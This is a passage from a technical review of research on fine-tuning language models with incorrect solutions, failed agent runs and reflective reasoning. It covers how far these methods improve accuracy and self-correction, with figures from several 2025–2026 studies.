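On the maths tests, students trained on right solutions scored an average of only 0.6 points higher than those trained on wrong ones. Even the larger gaps there are weak evidence, because one of the four tests has just 40 problems and the students answered each once. On the general tests, every student scored higher when trained on wrong solutions, by 12.0 points on average. Training on wrong solutions also raised scores by 4.1 points more than training on right ones on two further tests, in planning and medicine. Students trained on both kinds did about as well on the general tests as those trained on wrong solutions alone, so there was no need to remove the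 right ones.

Training on MMLU gave a weaker version of the same pattern. Models trained on correct solutions scored 2.4 points higher on the general tests, which now resembled the training data. Models trained on wrong solutions scored 2.0 points higher in maths and 1.4 higher in planning and medicine. The maths advantage came entirely from the three smaller student models. For the two larger ones, training on correct solutions worked as well or slightly better.

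### Why the wrong solutions may have helped

A wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. In one of the failed solutions, the model calculates a car's average speed from a graph. The marks on the distance axis are 40 miles apart, with two grid squares between them, but the model takes each square as 40 miles. It reads the distance as 320 miles instead of 160, correctly divides by five hours, and answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A student model that imitates this solution practices reading coordinates, checking a total and calculating a speed, but it also copies the misreading of the scale.

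Tian and colleagues also argue that wrong solutions reduce overfitting because they are more varied than right ones and so harder to memorise. The training loss did fall more slowly on wrong solutions. But overfitting during the later passes through the data can't explain most of the gap in scores. After five of the 20 passes, Qwen2.5-7B already scored 44.0% on MMLU-Pro when trained on wrong solutions and 30.3% when trained on right ones. The score with right solutions then rose to 32.7%, so further training did not make that model worse.

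Tian and colleagues also found a difference in how the students reason. During reasoning, the student trained on wrong solutions had about 36% higher entropy in its predictions, meaning that it spread its probability more widely over possible next tokens. It also used more words such as "maybe" and "wait". Tian and colleagues see this as broader exploration, and this student was indeed more likely to get at least one right answer in several tries. They did not test whether the higher entropy causes the better results.

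A more basic problem is that many of the failed solutions may have been correct. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assign each one an error type. It attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 maths failures (71%) to the evaluation system, meaning that the answer key was wrong or the checking program had misread a correct answer. For MMLU, the share was 23%. Gemini may have attributed too many failures to the evaluation system, but if its labels are roughly right, most of the "wrong" maths solutions were correct. The advantage on unfamiliar tests was also far larger for the maths data than for MMLU, where genuine errors were more common.

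If so, the two maths sets differed mainly in something other than correctness. Tian and colleagues do not report matching the sets by problem, and problems that a model fails or a grading program marks incorrectly are likely to be harder or have more complicated answers. The students may have learned more from the harder problems.

The general tests may also measure more than reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should score about 10%, yet untrained Llama scored 0.5%. The scoring program must have failed to recognise the format of most of its answers. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from learning to finish with a recognisable answer, and one kind of data may teach this better than the other.

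### GLOW: more weight for examples the model learns slowly

Tian and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method called GLOW (gain-based loss weighting). It uses all the solutions and gives more weight to those whose loss is falling slowly. If Δ is the amount by which an example's loss fell since the previous pass through the data, its weight is

w = α · (1 − σ(β · Δ))

where σ is the logistic function and α and β are constants. In the first pass, every weight is 1. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss fell by 0.01 gets a weight of 0.47, and one whose loss fell by 0.10 gets 0.23. The method never looks at whether a solution is right. Early in training, however, wrong solutions made up as much as 75–80% of the examples with the highest weight, and later their share fell towards half.

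GLOW raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points on the maths tests and 1.1 points on the general ones, compared with ordinary training on the same maths data. This is a fairer test than the comparison of right and wrong solutions, because only the weighting differs. Most of the large gain on the general tests came from including the failed solutions, and the weighting added little. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accuracy on these tests was 51.4% with right solutions alone, 65.6% with both kinds and 67.3% with GLOW.

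GLOW gives more weight to examples whose loss falls slowly. The model may still have something to learn from these examples, but the loss may also fall slowly because the solution is nonsensical or the answer key is wrong.

### Replacing wrong solutions with new correct ones

The obvious control is to add new correct solutions instead of wrong ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included a small version of this control in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a study of how well supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on maths carries over to other subjects. They used a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already gone through reinforcement learning to write solutions to about 17,000 maths problems, then fine-tuned the original model on those solutions. They tested it on 12 benchmarks outside maths, where it had averaged 33.8% before fine-tuning.

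With one correct solution per problem, the average was 38.7%. Increasing the number of correct solutions to 39,623 raised it considerably, and adding 98,641 wrong solutions, with every token in the loss, raised it further, to 43.7%. To check whether the model had simply benefited from more training, Hou and colleagues trained it on the correct solutions for three passes, which took roughly as much computation as one pass through the full set. The model did worse, so new wrong solutions helped more than repeated correct ones.

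When about 10,000 of the wrong solutions were replaced with newly generated correct ones, the average went from 43.7% to 43.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that the benefit comes from additional, varied reasoning and that the wrong answers contribute little. But the test is limited because only about a tenth of the wrong solutions were replaced. If replacing all of them would change the average by five points, replacing a tenth might change it by only half a point, which a test with a standard error of about 0.4 could easily miss.

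A study by Hou and colleagues also supports this explanation. They had two language models grade the intermediate reasoning in samples of 10,000 wrong solutions. One model judged it correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%. People who checked 200 of each model's labels disagreed with 3 and 15 of them, respectively. The wrong solutions thus contain much sound reasoning to imitate.

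The team also sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as arguments from symmetry or working with remainders, and found that larger training sets covered more of the rare ones. They then trained a model only on solutions that used the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times and got the right answer in 40 of those cases, while a model trained on the ordinary data used them 550 times and got the right answer in 108. Variety in the training data therefore affected how the model worked on other subjects, though this test does not show that wrong solutions are a better source of variety than correct ones.

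The scores partly depend on answer format, as they did for the students in *Learning from Mistakes*. When a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote one solution per problem, the trained model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below random guessing. A half-point difference in the average over 12 such tests is therefore weak evidence about reasoning.

### Leaving only the bad steps out of the loss

If failed attempts help because they contain good steps, training on the good steps alone should work better. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the software company JetBrains, tests this on agents that repair software. A critic model labels the harmful steps in failed runs, and those steps are masked during training. In a manual check of 20 failed runs, at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction. Most of the others explored the code or did something harmless.

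The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on attempts by a stronger model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. The figures are averages over seven runs.

| Training data | Faults repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed runs | 27.7 |
| 5,000 failed runs and 5,000 successful runs | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
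| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9 |
| Successful runs and masked failed runs together | 32.2 |

Training on failed runs alone produced 87% as much improvement as training on successful ones. The researchers explain that the student learns how a stronger model reasons and uses tools, whether or not the run succeeds. The same may be true in *Learning from Mistakes*, where most of the students were weaker than the model that wrote the solutions. A model that trains on its own failures has no stronger model to learn from, so these results don't show that it would improve as much.

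Adding unmasked failures to successes lowered the result here from 30.9% to 28.5%, unlike in the two maths studies. This may be because the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks. In *Learning from Mistakes*, too, wrong solutions helped mainly on unfamiliar tests.

Masking raised the result from 27.7% to 29.7% with failed runs alone and from 28.5% to 32.2% with the mixture. These comparisons are well matched because they used the same runs and changed only the loss. Masking made much less difference with the random mistakes in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

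The advantage over success-only training is less certain. It is only 1.3 points, or six or seven of the 500 faults, and the combined set appears to contain twice as many runs as the success-only set. Another 5,000 successful runs might have helped as much or more, but they would have taken more attempts to collect, since about 61% of the runs in the original collection failed. For a team that already has the failed runs, using them this way works better than throwing them away.

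A critic that is too lenient leaves harmful steps in the loss, while one that is too strict removes steps the model could usefully learn from. In one example, the critic marked a step as a mistake because the agent had started to fix the fault before reproducing it, against its instructions. The run still succeeded, so a step labeled a mistake doesn't always cause a failure.

### When faulty reasoning does harm

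Failed solutions are less useful when the errors run through the whole solution. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) measured the harm in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* by inserting errors into correct solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They first looked at failures by OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and identified six common types of error, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program then inserted one type of error into a solution and recalculated everything that followed from it.

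The researchers varied the type of error, its position (the first or last equation), and the share of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Including training on the original data, this gave 361 versions. The model had two tries at each test problem and succeeded if either answer was right.

SFT on the original solutions gave 43.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted solutions rose, to an average of 13.8% when all were corrupted. In the worst version, the model got almost nothing right. An error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last. This fits the idea that imitation is useful in proportion to the number of correct steps, because an early error spoils more of the solution.

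The most harmful combination was correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, and the least harmful was wrong reasoning followed by the right answer. This is partly because the test scores only the final answer. A model trained to write answers that contradict its reasoning will fail even when the reasoning is right, so the low scores don't only reflect damage to reasoning.

These results are compatible with the benefits of failed solutions found in the other studies. Misra and colleagues replaced good training data with deliberately corrupted versions, whereas Hou and colleagues added wrong solutions to correct ones. Misra and colleagues also tested the model on the same kind of problems it was trained on, so it could directly reproduce the mistakes it had learned.

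Misra and colleagues undid most of the damage by following SFT with reinforcement learning on the original GSM8K problems, rewarding correct answers. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst version ended 1.8 points below the one trained on correct solutions, which reached 60.7%. Reinforcement learning without prior SFT reached 35.0%.

The SFT examples did not need to contain correct reasoning. The researchers trained another copy of the model on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, this copy reached 69.3%, well above the model that had started with thousands of correct solutions. They conclude that SFT mainly taught the layout of an answer, while reinforcement learning taught the model to solve the problems. They also suspect that longer training on detailed solutions made the other model less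 likely to try different methods.

This recovery depended on a verifier and thousands of problems with correct answers. A team that fine-tunes on faulty reasoning in a field without reliable answer keys would have no comparable way to repair the damage. The experiment also covered only one small model and one set of simple problems, and the final tests used the same kind of problems as the training.

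## Whether training on reflective reasoning teaches models to fix mistakes

Most of the comparisons so far give a single score, but two studies look more closely at correction itself, and they seem to disagree. In *First Try Matters*, training on texts with more reflection improved first answers but hardly improved correction. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that training on about 5,000 reasoning texts was enough to make a model correct many errors it had previously ignored.

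### Finding the answers inside a long reasoning text

A reasoning model writes one long text in which it may reach an answer, check it, try another method and reach an answer again, whereas Gemini gave separate first and second tries in DeepMind's test. *First Try Matters* divides such texts by having a language model, gpt-oss-120b, list every line that states an answer to the problem or is only a trivial step away from one. If a problem asks for the last three digits of N, for example, a line that ends in N = 2016 counts as the answer 16.

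A separate program, not the model that lists the candidate answers, compares each one with the answer key. The text between one candidate answer and the next counts as a reflection. A reflection is confirming if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and correcting if a wrong answer becomes a right one.

Four people checked 426 candidate answers from 100 texts and found that the model had identified about 94% of them correctly. They saw only the lines the model had picked, so this figure doesn't cover answers it missed.

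### How often later reflection fixes a wrong answer

The researchers collected 3,427 texts from each of eight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) working on five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected it. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that are easier than those in AIME.

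| Model | MATH-500, first answer | MATH-500, final | AIME 2024, first answer | AIME 2024, final | Five sets, first answer | Five sets, final | Tokens after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.4 | 89.0 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 62.3 | 65.1 | 1,259 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2 | 97.4 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 84.7 | 3,305 |
| Magistral-Small | 94.0 | 97.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 6,477 |
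| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 3,114 |

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because most first answers were already right. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong corrects for this. On MATH-500, the result was 29–67% across the eight models. On AIME 2024, it was at most 9%, and one model got slightly worse. Reflection thus fixed a fair share of the errors on easy problems but very few on hard ones.

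Some of the apparent repairs on MATH-500 may not be real. If the model that lists candidate answers records a right answer in the wrong form, the checking program counts it as an error, and the model being tested appears to correct it later. With about 6% of candidate answers misidentified, this could account for a good part of a gain of three to five points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also reports that when DeepSeek-R1 kept checking after a first answer, it corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

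On hard problems, later solutions may be worse than the first. *FoE* compared first and later solutions to AIME 2025 problems from five models, leaving out cases where both were right. In the remaining cases, a right first solution was followed by a wrong one 13–19% of the time, and a wrong one was followed by a right one only 4–7% of the time. But in *First Try Matters*, Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, scored three points higher on its final answers than on its first answers to the same problems. Both results can be true if the model sometimes tries a wrong alternative and then returns to its first answer.

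The models also reflected more on easier problems, where they needed it less. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used GPT-5 to classify individual reflective steps and found that 40% to 58% of them only rechecked an earlier result, while others changed the method or revised an assumption. The share of rechecks was larger on easier problems.

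### Training on more reflection

To find out what reflections teach, the researchers built six training sets that differ in how long the reasoning continues after the first answer. They took correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and, separately, by Qwen3-8B, keeping only those that state the right answer more than six times. They then made six versions of each solution by cutting it at its first through sixth candidate answers, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the original model write the final reply. The "cut-at-1" set stops at the first answer, while "cut-at-6" also includes the checking and re-solving that follow.

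Texts with more reflection are longer, so the researchers reduced every set to 28 million tokens. This left 6,754 problems in the cut-at-1 set and 3,405 in the cut-at-6 set. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set and located the candidate answers in the fine-tuned models' texts as before.

Cut-at-6 training gave higher final accuracy than cut-at-1 training, mostly because first answers improved. Later corrections contributed a small amount, which varied with the source of the training solutions. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, final accuracy was 4.05 points higher, averaged over the two models, with 3.75 points from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. The cut-at-6 models used no more tokens than the cut-at-1 models to reach their first answer, but wrote 5,636 more after it. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, final accuracy was 3.8 points higher, with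 2.65 points from better first answers and 1.15 from later corrections.

A text that states the right answer more than six times consists largely of confirmations, so the extra reflections gave the models little practice in correcting a wrong answer, which would explain why correction improved so little. The improvement in first answers is harder to explain, since the cut-at-6 models saw only half as many problems. The researchers suggest that reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that variety in the training solutions affected how a model worked on other subjects. Replacing the reflections with independent solutions to the same problems, while keeping the number of tokens equal, would test this explanation directly.

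The researchers compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found the same pattern. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points in one and 7.7 in the other, but the contribution of later reflection rose by at most 0.3 points.

### Training on more corrections

A second experiment varied the number of corrections directly. The researchers found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a solution in which it corrected a wrong answer at least once and one in which it only confirmed a right answer. They built five training sets from these problems, using the corrective solution for a different share of the problems in each, from none to all. The table shows each trained model's accuracy and its correction rate, which is the chance that a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one. All figures are percentages.

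| Problems with a corrective solution | Llama, correction rate | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, correction rate | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 44.1 |
| 25 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 4.6 | 44.8 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 43.1 |
| 75 | 5.0 | 25.6 | 4.3 | 44.4 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 26.6 | 3.6 | 44.1 |

Adding corrections had no visible effect on either measure. Because all five sets use the same problems, this is the strongest evidence in *First Try Matters* against the idea that models learn to fix mistakes by imitating corrections.

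But the difference between the sets may have been too small to matter. The trained models wrote about 10,000 tokens per problem. If the training texts were about as long and each correction took up 300 tokens, corrections would make up only 3% of the loss, even in the set where every text contains one. The confirming solutions may also include corrections of intermediate steps before the first answer, which the experiment didn't count. And the mistakes in the training texts came from Qwen3-8B, so they may not have matched those of the weaker models being trained. Kumar and colleagues had already found this problem with fixed sets of corrections.

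In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), two fine-tuned models got 33% and 36% of problems right when they explicitly revised an earlier step, compared with 82% when they did not. This gap doesn't show that revising does harm, because models probably revise more often on problems that are harder for them, which would produce such a gap even if every revision helped.

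### The cost of reflection

In the first table, Magistral-Small wrote about five times as many tokens after its first answer as the distilled Llama model, for almost the same gain. Qwen3-8B used about 9,800 tokens for each correct first answer. Its later reflection took 3,305 tokens per problem and raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or about 94,000 tokens for each additional correct answer.

The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to recognise lines that contain a candidate answer, and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second classifier, which reads only the problem and predicts whether reflection is likely to correct an error. If it is, they let the model continue to its third candidate answer. With both classifiers, they saved 24.5% of the tokens and average accuracy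 was 81.8%.

The loss of 2.9 points raised the share of wrong answers from 15.3% to 18.2%, an increase of almost a fifth. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how serious a wrong answer is. Some of the loss may have come from the classifier stopping the model before it had reached an answer. On AIME 2024, stopping at the first detected answer lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although reflection had added only 0.4 points in the earlier analysis.

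### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui asked whether models fail to correct errors because they can't or because they don't try, and tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply of its own that already begins with the wrong answer. A model that corrects the user but not its own reply evidently has the knowledge needed to fix the error.

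The *self-correction blind spot* expresses the difference as a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

On one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 97.4% of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 65.5% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 65.5/97.4, or 33%. A blind spot of 0% means the model does equally well in both cases, and 100% means it never recovers from an error in its own reply.

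Tsui used three sets of errors. SCLI5 has 286 wrong answers to trivial questions, such as which letter follows A. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to grade-school word problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 maths solutions with real mistakes made by a language model. The table shows average accuracy in percent for 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

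| Test set | User's error | Error in own reply | Own reply, with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but usually continued without doing so.

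However, every example in the test contains an error. A model that always rejected what it had just written would not be penalized on this test, but on ordinary problems it would change right answers to wrong ones, as the untrained Gemini model often did in DeepMind's test. Tsui's results therefore don't show that adding "Wait" to every answer would raise accuracy overall.

The two versions also differ in whether the model has to respond. It must begin a reply after a user's message, but it can stop after a wrong answer in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from that of the error's source. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating them in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and always asked the model to audit that reasoning, so it had to respond. In some conditions, they also repeated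 the claim word for word as a user's message, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory.

Qwen2.5-72B named and rejected the wrong claim in 17% of maths problems without the repetition, and in 70% when the claim was repeated as a memory entry. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only seven points, so the apparent source matters. But these tests used only 30 problems per setting, and the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. The models often recalculated the right result without mentioning the wrong one.

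Tsui also found signs of the blind spot in the internal activations of two models. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tsui computed the average difference between the activations when an error was in the model's own reply and when the same error came from the user. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" moved the activations very little in this direction, so it seems to trigger correction in another way.

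### Fine-tuning on texts that contain corrections

Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary fine-tuning data, which contains finished answers and almost no corrections. In four common data sets of that kind, the median example has none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two data sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. The count is crude because it includes every "But" and "However", but the difference is very large.

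To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for two epochs on 5,306 reasoning texts from one of these data sets. The table shows accuracy and blind-spot rates, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

| Test set | User's error, before | After | Own reply, before | After | Blind spot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 13.6 | 61.9 | 83 | 9 |
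| GSM8K-SC | 65.2 | 55.6 | 1.9 | 36.3 | 97 | 35 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1 | 29.5 | 2.0 | 23.2 | 89 | 21 |

The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. This figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot ratio also falls when a model gets worse at correcting users' errors, as happened on two of the three sets. If accuracy after users' errors on GSM8K-SC had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot there would have been 44% instead of 35%. Still, the model recovered from more than a third of the errors that it had almost always ignored before.

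This happened even though over 98% of the training texts came from non-mathematical sources. Tsui had limited their length to 1,024 tokens, which removed most of the maths because maths solutions tend to be longer. The texts can't have taught the model much about arithmetic, so they probably taught it to reconsider what it had just written. This is fairly convincing evidence of transfer between subjects. The model seems to have carried over a habit that lets it use knowledge it already had, but the test doesn't show that it learned any new method for finding errors.

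Reasoning texts differ from ordinary answers in other ways too. For instance, they may train a model to keep writing after it has stated a result, which would give it more chances to notice a mistake. Tsui therefore repeated the fine-tuning on the same data with the error-correction content removed, and attributes a large share of the reduction to that content. This control may understate what the corrections contributed, because the remaining solutions still went through multiple-choice options and ruled out the wrong ones, which is much like trying an answer and rejecting it.

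Training on far more data of this kind led to more corrections. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a related Llama model of the same size on 600,000 reasoning texts, and that model recovered from 59.9% of the GSM8K-SC errors in its own reply.

### Why the two results are compatible

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It recovered from 60% of the planted errors on GSM8K-SC and 49% of those on PRM800K-SC. When it solved problems by itself in *First Try Matters*, reflection after the first answer raised its accuracy by only 2.8 points, a gain equal to 7% of its wrong first answers. The model can thus correct many errors that others give it, but few of its own wrong answers.

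A model's own errors are more likely than planted ones to come from a misunderstanding, because planted errors usually interrupt problems the model can solve. Wu and colleagues' tests also suggested this, and Tsui's data supports it. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's errors. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the planted errors on GSM8K-SC when they were presented as the user's, but only 10% of its own errors, presented the same way, on a mixed set of maths problems, or 12% without the olympiad-level problems. Removing the blind spot would therefore not be enough to fix most natural errors.

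The studies also count corrections differently. Planted errors often occur in the middle of a solution, whereas *First Try Matters* counts corrections only after the first complete answer. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 30 of 100 problems, fixes 20 of these mistakes before it reaches an answer, and fixes one of the other 10 afterwards. Its first-answer accuracy is 90% and later reflection adds only one point, although the model has corrected 21 of its 30 mistakes. Some of the improvement in first answers after cut-at-6 training could therefore come from better correction before the first answer. The experiment can't rule this out, because it didn't check that earlier reasoning for corrected mistakes.

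Some evidence suggests that models correct themselves more readily at this early stage. *FoE* interrupted Qwen3-8B with a message that pointed to an error made early in its reasoning. While the model was still working on its first solution, it corrected the error in 67% of cases. During later solutions, it changed only the wording in 64% of cases and refused to correct the error in another 31%. This tendency to keep the faulty reasoning resembles the collapse onto the first answer in DeepMind's experiment, though Qwen3-8B had not been trained on pairs of answers.

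Fine-tuning on reflective texts therefore seems to make models more likely to reconsider, which helps most with errors they can recognise. Neither study shows that it makes them much better at recognising the errors that remain in their completed answers.

### What a test of both would need

To test both questions, researchers could train one model on data with corrections and another on data without them, keeping the problems and the number of tokens the same. Each model would then solve new problems from the beginning, and the researchers would count the mistakes it corrects both before and after its first answer.

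They would also have each model continue from three kinds of partial solution: some with planted errors, some with the model's own errors, and some without errors. The error-free ones would show how often the training makes a model abandon sound reasoning, which Tsui's test can't detect. For the problems where the model made its own errors, it would also need to try several times from the beginning. If it usually solves a problem from the beginning but fails when it continues from its own mistake, the mistake is causing the failure. If it fails either way, it probably can't solve the problem, and a habit of reconsidering won't help much.

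The pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* comes closest to testing this, since it had the same models both continue from a faulty partial solution and solve the original problem from scratch. The researchers replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of a model's ordinary training steps with SFT on verified corrections. All three versions recovered from the faulty solutions less often than the model with only ordinary training, and accuracy from scratch could also fall.

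The corrections replaced ordinary training, so a model might have done worse simply because it missed that training. In a control that used a four-billion-parameter model and kept the faulty beginnings the same, the decline in recovery came from the corrections themselves. But there were only 20 to 25 test questions, and harder ones would leave more errors to correct, giving the training a better chance to show an effect.

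## Reflection data combined with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning seems to give models the habit of reconsidering their answers, but not much skill at finding the errors. Reinforcement learning might teach that skill, because it rewards a check or a retry only when the final answer is right. But it can only strengthen behavior a model already shows some of the time, so some teams first use supervised fine-tuning to instil the habit. Others use reflections only during training, to help the model find better answers that it then learns to give without reflecting.

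### The Countdown experiment

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) examines why two similar models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, responded so differently to the same reinforcement learning. Both models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with low accuracy, but after 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

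Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. It stayed at 30–35% in two control versions, where the reasoning was either empty or consisted of placeholder tokens of the same length as Claude's, so longer output alone did not explain the improvement.

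In another version, all of Claude's solutions ended in wrong answers but still showed checking and backtracking. After reinforcement learning, Llama trained on these solutions did as well as Llama trained on correct ones. The reinforcement learning used a verifier that rewarded only right answers, so the fine-tuning only had to make the model try several approaches, some of which would earn a reward. Misra and colleagues' model recovered in a similar way from eight examples with false sums.

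Claude's solutions may also have taught Llama things other than the four habits Gandhi and colleagues studied, such as which combinations to try first. Placeholder tokens don't control for that, but a second experiment comes closer. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the habits, then had the same model rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens for each. Llama matched Qwen after training on the pages with the habits, but improved little after training on the others.

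Countdown suits these habits unusually well because checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to depend on other habits.

### SkillFactory: building demonstrations from a model's own attempts

Claude had to demonstrate the habits for Llama. Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, build the demonstrations from the model's own work instead:

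1. The model attempts each of 4,000 three-number Countdown puzzles 64 times, 16 times with each of four prompts, and a program checks the answers.
2. The model writes four reflections on each attempt, each ending in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers keep only reflections with the right verdict.
3. For each training text, they choose between one and five right attempts and a smaller number of wrong ones, together with their reflections.
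4. They shuffle these, put a right attempt last, and join them with phrases such as "My previous answer was incorrect. I will now try again."

The attempts come from separate runs, so none was written in response to the reflection before it. The text only looks like a correction, much as in DeepMind's Pair-SFT data. If there are enough right and wrong attempts, these rules give an average of three right attempts for every wrong one, and about 46% of the texts contain no failure.

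The filter on verdicts is also weak. If a model guessed four verdicts at random for each attempt, at least one would be right for 94% of attempts. A kept reflection can therefore give bad reasons for a right verdict, just as a right second answer in ReflectEvo could follow a false diagnosis.

After SFT on these texts, the model went through reinforcement learning (RL) on another 1,000 three-number puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sprague and colleagues then tested it on puzzles with four to six numbers and on different tasks: forming acronyms, unscrambling letters, multiplication, commonsense questions and grade-school maths. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The last column gives results for a model that first trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

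| Model | Test | Untrained | SkillFactory, SFT only | RL only | SkillFactory, then RL | R1's solutions, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | harder Countdown | 1.9 | 2.8 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 21.2 |
| | other tasks | 26.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harder Countdown | 14.4 | 28.0 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| | other tasks | 54.8 | 53.1 | 32.9 | 54.1 | 70.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | harder Countdown | 23.6 | 37.5 | 51.1 | 65.3 | 59.6 |
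| | other tasks | 47.5 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 80.0 |

With the smallest model, SFT on reflection data hardly raised accuracy on harder Countdown by itself, but it made later reinforcement learning much more effective. SFT on R1's solutions gave a far better score before reinforcement learning (11.7%) but a worse one afterward, so a model's score after SFT is a poor guide to how much it will gain from reinforcement learning. SFT on successful attempts only, as in STaR, led to 9.7% after reinforcement learning, which was lower than reinforcement learning achieved without it.

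The smallest model's advantage depended on how similar the test puzzles were to the training puzzles. It solved 42.1% of puzzles with four numbers, compared with 18.7% for reinforcement learning alone. With six numbers, it solved 13.9%, against 14.1%.

On the other tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 21 points higher with SkillFactory than with reinforcement learning alone, but no higher than before any training. Reinforcement learning alone had cut its accuracy on grade-school maths from 80.7% to 5.7%, probably by disrupting how the model writes its answers rather than its ability to do arithmetic. SkillFactory prevented this damage but added no ability. OLMo-3 is a better example of transfer, since it gained almost ten points over reinforcement learning alone.

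The reflections seem to matter for transfer. When Sprague and colleagues removed them from the smallest model's data but kept the repeated attempts, average accuracy on the other tasks fell from 32.0% to 23.3%, below the untrained model. But the model's verdicts were much less reliable on those tasks. The researchers measured them with F1, which combines the share of "incorrect" verdicts that are right with the share of wrong answers that receive one. F1 for wrong answers was 0.81 in three-digit multiplication and 0.82 in unscrambling letters, which the researchers describe as broadly effective, but a model that rejects everything would score 0.89 if 80% of answers were wrong. For "correct" verdicts, the scores were only 0.35 and 0.34.

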